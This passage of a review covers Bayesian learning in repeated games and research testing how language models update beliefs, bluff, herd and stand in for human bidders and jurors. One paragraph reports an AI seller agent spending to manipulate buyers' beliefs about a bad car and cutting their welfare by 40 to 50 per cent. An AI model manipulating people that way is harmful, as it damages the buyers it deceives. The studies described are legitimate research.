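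Two priors had consistent effects across games. One favoured types against which the program would earn a lot, and tended to raise the program's own payoffs. Albrecht and colleagues compare using this prior to optimism, because the program starts by acting as if it had met a favourable opponent and soon corrects itself if it has not. The other favoured types that would earn a lot against the program, and tended to raise the opponent's payoffs and the total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect.

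In Harsanyi's theory, the prior describes the situation, and players derive their beliefs from it. Here the most profitable prior was inaccurate, since the prior did not affect the opponent's type.

### When the true type is missing

In these experiments the right type was always on the list. Albrecht and colleagues also consider what happens when it isn't. Suppose a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the program only has to match her once to finish its task. If its list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", both types are wrong about half the time, but both predict her second move correctly, so the program finishes by then.

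Now suppose that the only type on the list alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The program then chooses the wrong side in every round, always predicting that the next attempt will succeed. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only compares the types on the list with each other, so the only type keeps all the probability however badly it predicts. Similarly, one of 1,000 poker strategies won out over the others even though the prior described the opponent poorly.

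One remedy is to add a method that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. As its predictions improve, the posterior gives it more weight. Another is to test the types themselves during play. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether the partner's actions could plausibly have come from a given type, and it was highly accurate in their experiments. Bayes' rule does not include such a test, and a player who knew that her common prior was correct would not need one.

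### Whether Bayesian learners reach equilibrium

The program's partners were mostly not Bayesian, but in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked what happens when every player learns in this way. In their model, the players repeat a game without end. Each knows her own payoffs, has a prior over the others' complete strategies, and always chooses a best reply to her beliefs. Their priors can differ. The theorem requires only that nobody gives probability zero to anything that can happen. This condition holds if everyone's prior gives some weight to the others' true strategies, which theorists call a grain of truth. Eventually the players' predictions become as accurate as one likes, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

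The predictions improve because the opponent can surprise the player only a limited number of times. Suppose he never randomises, and she gives his true strategy a prior probability of 1/1,000. She must then give the sequence of moves he makes a probability of at least 1/1,000. Each time she gives his next move a chance of 50 per cent or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. Ten such surprises would bring it below 1/1,000, so she can have at most nine, however long the game lasts.

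The result covers only what players see, so, like the program that could not tell the two punishing types apart, they may never learn what would have happened after a move nobody made. Albrecht and colleagues cite 2004 work by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine on players who start with different priors. These players can reach a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone is right about what happens but may be wrong about what would follow a different choice. The theorem also doesn't determine which of a repeated game's many equilibria the players will approach.

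John Nachbar showed in 1997 that it is hard to meet the "grain of truth" condition, which requires each player to consider the other's real rule possible. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors follow fixed rules without randomising, and both meet the condition. Each would eventually predict the other's moves and win every round. Since both can't win, at least one must have left out the other's rule. If she adds it, her beliefs and best replies change, and her new rule may not be among the possibilities the other player considers. Nachbar's general result is that in certain repeated games, players cannot both predict correctly and reply optimally to their predictions. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that they can do both if they need to predict well only along the path that play actually takes, except in one class of games with strongly opposed interests.

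### An extension to language-model agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents that have not been trained for the games they play. These agents do not reliably choose the best action for a given belief, because a language model's output is partly random. Kang therefore assumes that the agent draws one opponent strategy from its posterior and plays the best reply to it. This is one of the three methods that Southey and colleagues used in poker.

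The agent loses something by replying to a single guess. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the loss is at most the chance that two independent draws from the posterior would differ, which is

1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the strategies. For the posterior of 8/9 and 1/9 in the last row of the table above, that is about 0.20. As the posterior concentrates on one strategy, the loss disappears, and Kalai and Lehrer's argument applies again. Kang proves that play then approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game and stays close to it.

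The proof makes the strong assumptions that each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and that the evidence eventually singles out that strategy or others that would give the agent the same payoffs. It also doesn't cover the class of games that Norman excluded, which includes rock-paper-scissors. Kang cites other research for the claim that language models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which should be tested by direct measurement.

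The theory also predicts that an agent that only forecasts the opponent's next move and replies to it will reach an equilibrium of the single round, but not one that depends on future rewards. To test these predictions, Kang had pairs of Qwen 3.5-27B agents play five games for at least 200 rounds, including the prisoner's dilemma and a market in which the seller can cheat on quality. Some agents chose an action directly, some first predicted the opponent's next move, and some used the sampling method. By rounds 190 to 200, nearly all were playing actions that belong to some equilibrium. The only exception was the direct method in the market game, which scored zero. This test is easy to pass, because even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as an equilibrium.

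In a harder test, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy for the agent to expect from its opponent. Agents that used the sampling method followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5 per cent of the late rounds in every game, and the others never did. When agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the figures were 73 to 79 per cent for the sampling method and at most 15 per cent for the others.

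These results support the theorem more than the claim that language models satisfy its assumptions unaided. In the sampling method, the model only picks a label for the opponent from a short list. A separate procedure then simulates several replies and selects the best, so the planning takes place outside the model. The experimenter wrote the list, and the prompt named the strategy to expect, which supplies much of the grain of truth that Nachbar found hard to guarantee. Both players were also copies of the same model with the same list. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program or a person would have no guarantee that its list contained the right type.

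## Language models as players with hidden information

Kang's theorem about language-model agents assumes that they update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and is not explicitly trained to keep a probability for each type of opponent. Researchers have therefore tested whether models form accurate beliefs about hidden facts, revise those beliefs correctly and act on them. In the most detailed of these studies, the researchers could usually read the hidden facts more accurately from a model's internal state than from its stated answers, but the models made poor use of this information when choosing what to do.

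### Measuring updates against Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian coherence coefficient, a measure that does not require a game. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the writer's favourite author. The researcher then adds evidence, such as a remark that the writer prefers social observers, and measures the two probabilities again. To get the likelihoods, the researcher puts each author's name first and measures the probability of the remark.

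If the model follows Bayes' rule, evidence x should change the logarithm of the odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [b₁(z)/b₁(z′)] − log [b₀(z)/b₀(z′)] = log [P(x | z)/P(x | z′)]

Here z and z′ are two possibilities, and b₀ and b₁ are the model's beliefs before and after the evidence. The coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many cases. A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose changes were always half the expected size would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the observed changes against the expected ones, which is 1 for a perfect Bayesian. This slope corresponds to the power c in Grether's formula.

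The models tested came from five families and had up to about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None had received the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Larger models were more coherent, with coefficients from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. But every model updated too little, and the slopes reported for ten of them lie between 0.30 and 0.48.

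People's c averages about 0.38 in comparable urn experiments, but the resemblance may mean little because Grether's formula uses the true likelihoods, while this measure uses the model's own. A model that is badly wrong about what social observers write could still be perfectly coherent.

### Reading a belief from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, brought the measure into games. They mainly used three models whose internal workings are open to inspection, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and had them play:

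- Repeated matrix games, in which the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past choices, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chooses A.
- A larger version of Kuhn's poker game, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon, in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon that the others catch can still win by guessing the word.

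Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that they use "incomplete information" more broadly than Harsanyi did. In most of the matrix games, the model is unsure how the opponent behaves, but its payoffs are known.

They obtained the models' beliefs in two ways. The simpler was to ask, for instance, which card an opponent most likely held. The other used hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. They recorded these numbers at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose an action, in thousands of games where they knew the hidden fact. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the hidden fact from a weighted sum of the numbers, and tested it on new games. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. Accurate predictions on new games would show that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses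 it.

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder method because they could not fit an ordinary probe.

To test whether the probe does the inference itself, the same kind of weighted sum was fitted directly to the payoffs and past choices for Llama. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chooses A, a task close to simple counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did much better. So the model had done some of the work of inferring the opponent's type.

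### Working out the opponent's type

In the test of types, the prompt describes two possible opponents. In one example, the first type chooses A 28 per cent of the time and the second type 63 per cent. Each A multiplies the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. If the odds start even, they are nearly 8 to 1 after five As and three Bs.

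The harder versions require more steps. In one, rounds are blue or red and each type behaves differently in each colour, so the model must keep a count for each colour and combine the two. Another, the closest match to Harsanyi's theory, has types that differ only in their payoffs, so the model must work out how each type would play in equilibrium before it can compare the types with the record of play.

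The models' accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the best possible accuracy. The table gives the accuracy a perfect Bayesian would reach after eight rounds of each printed example, assuming even prior odds and, in the colour version, four rounds of each colour. The models' figures are averages over many such games.

| Inferences needed | Chance of A for the two types in the example | Perfect Bayesian | Models' internal beliefs |
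|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28% or 63% | 85% | Above 75% for the larger models |
| Two | Blue: 50% or 80%; red: 82% or 5% | 98% | Below 65% |
| Three | 51% or 70%, implied by payoffs | 72% | No better, sometimes near chance |

Weak evidence may explain part of the poor result with three inferences, but it probably doesn't explain the fall in performance from one to two, because the colours make the types in the example easier to tell apart.

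Accurate beliefs and good choices did not go together. In a separate run with the payoffs in every prompt, Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94 per cent of the time in the three-inference version, and Qwen3 did so 86 per cent of the time. Both did better in this version than in the one-inference version, although the type was hardest to read from their hidden states in the three-inference version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past choices without working out a type. A good reply is therefore weak evidence that a player, human or model, has inferred its opponent's type.

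### Updates that shrink as the game goes on

In the example with 28 and 63 per cent, seeing an A should raise the log odds on the second type by 0.81. A belief that moves from 50 to 60 per cent raises them by 0.41, half as much as it should. Sobotka and colleagues compared the observed and correct changes in log odds in 800 matrix games and calculated the coherence coefficient separately for each round. For poker, they estimated the likelihoods from the probability that the opponent's model would assign to each action if it held each card.

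In the early rounds, internal beliefs were much more coherent than stated ones, but their coherence fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and within three turns in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and then dropped, so later evidence still moved its beliefs in the right direction, but too little. Stated beliefs also became less coherent, so a flaw in the probe can't fully explain the decline.

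Sobotka and colleagues also tested how easily they could recover each of the opponent's past choices from Llama's hidden states in round 15. The first and most recent choices were easiest to recover, and those in the middle were hardest. A Bayesian who knows that the opponent's strategy is fixed should weight every round equally. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit the difference between rounds by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between, but they did not run that experiment.

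### Beliefs that do not guide choices

To test whether the models used what they had inferred, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to each internal belief in the matrix games. This reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, since any chance of choosing the worse action lowers the expected payoff, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play closed only 34 per cent of the gap in payoff between random and perfect choice. Replying to its internal belief would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

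Some of the bad choices had causes other than a failure to use beliefs. The payoffs were drawn at random, so in about half of the games one action was better whatever the opponent did. A model that chose badly in those games had misread or ignored the payoffs. The errors also came partly from a preference for the letter A. The model often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but chose B with a much lower probability when B was best. It still favoured A when B was listed first.

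They also tried to change the models' beliefs directly. They shifted the hidden states along the direction the probe associated with a different opponent, and compared the resulting choices with those the model made when it really faced that opponent. In the matrix games, this moved choices the right way about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about chance level. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed choices much more, but did not reliably improve payoffs. The experiments don't settle whether the models hold accurate beliefs but convert them badly into choices, or whether something other than the belief the probe reads drives their choices.

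Kingston and colleagues had three smaller models, Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, play five small games, including Kuhn poker. They asked the models for their beliefs and compared these with the equilibrium posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to correct the belief. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet should give a probability of 0.25 that the opponent has the jack, so an answer of 0.5 has an error of 0.25.

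The models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. This was better than giving every possibility the same probability, which would have produced an error of about 0.35, but worse than ignoring the opponent's moves and keeping the prior, which would have produced errors of 0.17 to 0.23.

Their choices also had little to do with their stated beliefs. Between 39 and 53 per cent were best replies to those beliefs, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random choices. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varies with what the player sees, the model's action never varied. OLMo, for example, ignored its card throughout Kuhn's game.

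These results depend on the wording and settings. With an earlier prompt, OLMo did respond to its card most of the time. The request for a belief described the opponent as unexploitable, but the request for an action did not, which may explain some of the mismatch.

### A bluffing study that corrected itself

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play a bluffing game. Each of two players gets a private value from 1 to 6, claims a value that must be at least as high, and sets a level at which to challenge the other player's claim. The player with the higher claim earns 3, and a tie earns each player 1. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

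If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 1/3. In the equilibrium they computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 comes from a player with a 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and from an honest player with probability 1/6. By Bayes' rule it is a bluff with probability

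(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3

The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5, so a challenger is always indifferent.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that the models' bluffing settled within 4 per cent of a target rate of 0.34. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew this finding after checking the transcripts, because they had derived the target from payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. The target was meant to be the bluffing rate for players with values of 3 or less, but in the game's equilibrium those players bluff two thirds of the time.

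The data were also faulty. Models that reason at length before answering often hit a length limit and returned nothing, and the software recorded a claim of 1, which can't be a bluff. This happened in 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves and 86 per cent of GPT-5 mini's. Counting these as honest claims pulled the average bluff rate down towards the target. Among real answers, the bluff rate for low values moved between 0.48 and 0.64 without settling.

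Five models gave enough real answers to analyse. With low values, their bluff rates ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 73 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A single fixed rate for each model predicted its choices in held-out games at least as well as the equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall rate was near the predicted two thirds, but it bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3. In the equilibrium, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not claim that this equilibrium is the only one, so another might fit better.

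They also tried three descriptions of the same rules, a change that would not affect a player who reasoned from the payoffs. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time under the original description and 65 to 67 per cent under two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 58 or 59 per cent. The paper's first version had reported that both models stopped bluffing entirely under the plainer descriptions, because of another software error. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and the plainer ones showed the range of allowed claims more clearly, so it is hard to say what changed GPT-4o mini's behaviour.

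### Cascades among agents

People who guess in turn tend to start following others later than they should. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, found a similar tendency in language-model agents deciding in turn whether to buy a new car. Each agent saw the earlier decisions and a private message of known accuracy. If the message is right 70 per cent of the time, a Bayesian agent should ignore it once the earlier decisions make one answer more than 70 per cent likely.

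The agents reacted too little to messages that agreed with what they already believed and too much to messages that contradicted it. They therefore needed stronger evidence from others before they joined a cascade. Kovach and colleagues' participants, who judged ages from photographs, also changed their judgements most when advice contradicted a firm belief. The main text of the paper on the agents doesn't name the model, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other models.

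Another agent in the same study chose, at a cost, how accurate each buyer's message would be. When its goal was to sell the car whatever its quality, it often spent heavily to change buyers' unfavourable beliefs and stopped spending once they were convinced. If the car was bad, this control reduced the buyers' total welfare by 40 to 50 per cent, even though the rules barred the agent from falsifying messages or hiding their accuracy.

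Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found much stronger herding. They adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Agents built on 13 models each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one group for each model, agents could not see what others did. In 16 other groups of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs came first.

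When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of the isolated agents. This shift was about nine times as large as in people when songs were in random order, and about four times as large when songs were ranked by popularity. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among isolated agents did in 12 of the 13 models with random order and in all 13 with ranking. Among people, this was true only with ranking. Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human benchmark when songs were ranked. Hashemi and colleagues report that cascades among models were less likely than human ones to correct themselves.

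This is consistent with the car experiment. An agent choosing four songs from 48 titles had little information besides the counts, while the car buyers knew exactly how accurate their messages were. The song experiment also can't show that the agents followed others more than Bayes' rule allows, because the correct choice can't be calculated without knowing how accurate the counts are. The comparison with people is loose too, since they listened to the music and the agents read lyrics.

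### Which models the results cover

None of the identified models in these studies came out after March 2026. The table lists them by year of first release:

| Study | 2024 or earlier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3 | | |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B), gpt-oss 20B, GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini |
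| Kingston and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B, Mistral Nemo 12B | | |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 | MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B), Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Next 80B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

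Sobotka and colleagues used only stated beliefs for the most recent models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, because they could not inspect their hidden states. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, stated more accurate beliefs than the open models in almost every test. They also identified the opponent's type more often when they had to combine two inferences than when they needed only one, as a perfect Bayesian would in the paper's printed examples. Their coherence still declined over the rounds, but more slowly, and their preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

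GPT-5.4 mini, answering without written reasoning, still lost accuracy when it had to combine inferences. In matrix games with two actions, it mostly acted on its stated beliefs. Choosing the best reply to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of these games, but in 28.1 per cent of games with a third action. A newer model that plays the two-action games perfectly could still fail in slightly larger ones.

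## Language models as stand-ins for human subjects

A model that updated its beliefs perfectly and always chose the best reply would be a strong player but a poor substitute for a person. Some economists want a realistic substitute because auction designers need to know how people will actually bid, mistakes included, and human subjects are expensive to recruit and pay. Shah and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400, and estimated that a comparable human experiment would cost about $15,000.

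### Simulated bidders in seven auctions

Shah and colleagues tested five models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning, GPT-5 mini reasons before it answers, and Llama 3 8B is small. Each simulated bidder bid once against two copies of the same model, with instructions to maximise its expected profit.

Four of the seven settings were sealed first-price and second-price auctions, each run with private values and with a common value. The fifth was a second-price auction with affiliated values, in which each bidder knows her own value but part of it is common to everyone, so a high value suggests that the others' values are high too. The last two settings ran this auction as an ascending clock, with bidders learning when rivals drop out in the open version but not in the closed one.

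To compare settings, Shah and colleagues score a group of bids by

100 × (average distance from the equilibrium bid) / (average equilibrium bid)

In a first-price auction with three bidders and private values, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of a bidder's value. Someone who always bids 80 per cent of her value therefore bids a fifth too much and scores 20. A dash marks fewer than ten usable bids:

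| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
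| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Open clock | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The models' errors differ in size from people's. Shah and colleagues worked out a plausible range for each human figure in the five settings without a common value, and no model fell inside the range in more than two settings.

The models also often err in a different direction from people. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92 per cent of the human bids that differed from the bidder's value were above it. Among the models' bids that differed from the value, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were below it, but about two thirds of Claude's were above it. In first-price auctions, all three models overbid, as people do.

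### Which auctions are harder

The three large non-reasoning models do better at ranking the auctions by difficulty. Shah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o agreed with people on eight of the ten pairs among the five settings without a common value, for a correlation of 0.60. Claude and Gemini, with enough data for four settings, each scored 0.67.

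The rankings cover so few auction settings that high scores could arise by chance. A random ranking of five settings would score 0.60 or more 12 per cent of the time, and a random ranking of four would score 0.67 or more 17 per cent of the time. The firmest finding is one large difference. With private values, people's errors were 4.4 times as large in first-price auctions as in second-price ones, and the three models' errors were 2.5 to 9 times as large.

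With private values, GPT-5 mini bid so close to the equilibrium that there were hardly any errors to rank. In the clock auctions, it immediately stated the right strategy instead of going through the procedure price by price, so it made no bids. Llama made large errors and did better in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

In common-value auctions, all five models, like people, made larger errors under first-price rules than under second-price rules. GPT-5 mini also made substantial errors in these auctions. Winning GPT-4o bidders in first-price auctions lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. In second-price auctions, they gained an average of $1.30 with four bidders but lost $2.83 with seven.

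The common-value percentages for the models are doubtful, though. The simulated object was always worth between 20 and 29 dollars, but a signal could be wrong by up to 20 dollars. The equilibrium formula in the paper's appendix assumes a range of values much wider than the error in the signals. With these numbers, it gives a bid of about 36 dollars for a signal of 25, although the object is worth at most 29. GPT-4o's losses are better evidence of a winner's curse, because a bidder can always avoid losing money by bidding nothing.

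### Rebuilt human benchmarks

Shah and colleagues rebuilt the human bids from published statistics, and the score for first-price auctions is probably too high. At most 70 per cent of the rebuilt first-price bids exceed the equilibrium bid, compared with 78 per cent in Kagel and Levin's experiment.

The human first-price auctions also had five bidders and the simulated ones three, so the same score can reflect different bids. A score of 25 from overbidding means bidding one's full value against four rivals but 83 per cent of it against two. Claude's score of 24.1 is close to the human 24.8, but this does not show that Claude bids as people do. Shah and colleagues accept that the benchmarks are too rough for comparing sizes and use them only for directions and rankings.

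Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave eleven models from 2024 or earlier the instructions from nine well-known experiments on business decisions. They compared the models' choices with human data from a large project that had repeated the experiments. The larger models usually reproduced an experiment's main effect, but their choices varied much less than people's. In four of the nine experiments, this difference in spread made up more than 70 per cent of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B's choices and the human data.

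One of the nine was Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's test of regret, in which people bid slightly less if they also learned how much they had overpaid. Five of the eleven models reproduced the effect at a strict level of significance, while only one of Long and Tong's four repetitions with people gave a significant result. This suggests that a model can match a published finding more consistently than new participants do.

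### Reading quality from a queue

No model fully reproduced an experiment by Mirko Kremer and Laurens Debo, which resembles the urn games. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product of unknown quality, and each purchase can lengthen the wait for the next customer. A customer who doesn't buy keeps $4.00. A low-quality product is worth $3.00 after a one-week wait and $1.00 less for each extra week, and a high-quality product is worth $3.50 more than a low-quality one. If the two qualities are equally likely, buying is worth $4.75 on average after one week and $3.75 after two, so a customer who knows nothing more should buy only if the wait is one week.

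Now suppose each customer has an even chance of knowing the product's quality. A long wait then suggests informed customers bought it, and a short one suggests they stayed away. People respond to both signs. DeepSeek-V3 responded only to the long wait. When the wait was three weeks, its uninformed customers bought 0.7 per cent of the time if nobody could know the quality and 89 per cent if some might. When it was one week, they nearly always bought in both cases. GPT-4 responded only to the short wait. When some customers might be informed, its purchase rate at one week fell from 100 to 12 per cent, but it avoided longer waits in both cases.

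Some of the smaller models failed for another reason. Their informed customers often chose wrongly, even though they only had to compare two known amounts, so the queue carried little information about quality. In a simulation with several agents, one agent's errors can remove the evidence that another is supposed to interpret.

### Closer to the textbook than people

Similar gaps appear in games without hidden information. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies of models in strategic games. Models were mostly fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to equilibrium. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of single prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. In another, models with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game and further from how people play it. The review rarely gives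 the size of these gaps because it relies largely on abstracts. Two of the fifteen studies had no human data.

Teo suggests that human play is the theoretical solution plus an error that comes from limited ability to calculate, and that a model lacks this error because its training data contain the solution. This explanation fits GPT-5 mini's bids in private-value auctions. It fits the prisoner's dilemma badly, because the textbook answer is to defect and GPT-3.5 departed from it more than people did. The winner's curse is also a textbook topic, but GPT-5 mini made sizeable errors in common-value auctions.

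*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests whether language models reason a fixed number of steps, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks 50 on average, level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22, while the equilibrium is 0. People average about 37, with guesses spread over several levels.

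Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, only widened the clusters. Larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they reasoned further, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which does not fit the scale because it is two steps down from 100 instead of from 50. Pooling models with different settings raised a measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200, but a similar spread does not show that the models reasoned as people do.

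Teo's second game was a ten-round public goods game, in which four players repeatedly choose how much to put in a shared fund. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while models of every size raised theirs slightly on average. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it matched that amount about as closely as people do. The model could act on a belief it was given, but it did not form a new one as the game went on.

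This may not hold for stronger models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. According to Teo, these models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, whereas the Qwen models rarely did.

### The beliefs a model starts with

A language model standing in for a person should also start with human expectations, such as the homemade prior that Camerer and Weigelt inferred from lending games. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to measure models' expectations in a game where one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. A model saw five past transactions and predicted what share the next person would return. The researchers generated five new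 transactions from its prediction, showed them to the model, and repeated this 30 times. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the starting data gradually stop mattering and its predictions settle into its prior.

Of 20 models, GPT-4.1 had expectations closest to the human benchmark, an average return of 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. However, the benchmark describes what people returned, which may differ from what others expected of them. The method also relies on Bayesian updating, and other models have updated too little in direct tests.

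### Telling a model how to err

Researchers can also describe a human bias to a model and ask it to behave accordingly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model playing the court saw the evidence in three stages and decided each time whether to convict. Its instructions specified a rule for updating beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, Grether's formula with chosen powers, or a rule under which beliefs move only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. When beliefs start from the prior, this last rule is the one Fong and colleagues used for cursed players.

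The larger models mostly changed their verdicts in the direction the rule implied. When the strongest evidence of guilt came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87 per cent of cases at the first stage under Bayes' rule and in 26 per cent under the partial rule. But the conviction rate of gpt-oss 120B, also a fairly large model, rose from 94 to 98 per cent. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not follow the rules consistently.

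Cheng and colleagues also report that models convicted more often when the evidence of guilt came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's final verdict can't depend on the order of the evidence. But the rates they tabulate come from the first stage, when models given different orders have seen different evidence, so a Bayesian's verdicts would differ too. Only third-stage verdicts can be used to test for a non-Bayesian order effect.

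They also fitted Grether's formula to verdicts from 446 real court sessions and gave the fitted powers to the models. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts 5 to 9 per cent better than when they were given a description of a judge's character. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the powers to verdicts from the same sessions. Agents instructed this way are useful for testing an auction or an argument on bidders or jurors of a known kind, but they can't show that people follow the rule, because the researcher gave it to them.

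### When the model recognises the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) criticises simulations in which the instructions produce the result. It audits 576 simulations and repeats five of them. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

Another objection is that models may already know the experiment. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the simulation instructions and correctly named the study's purpose in 65 per cent of cases, rising to 84 per cent for strategic games and social dilemmas. Older models did so in 51 per cent of cases in a pilot study, but that study used a different and much smaller set of papers, so the difference is only weak evidence that newer models are better at this.

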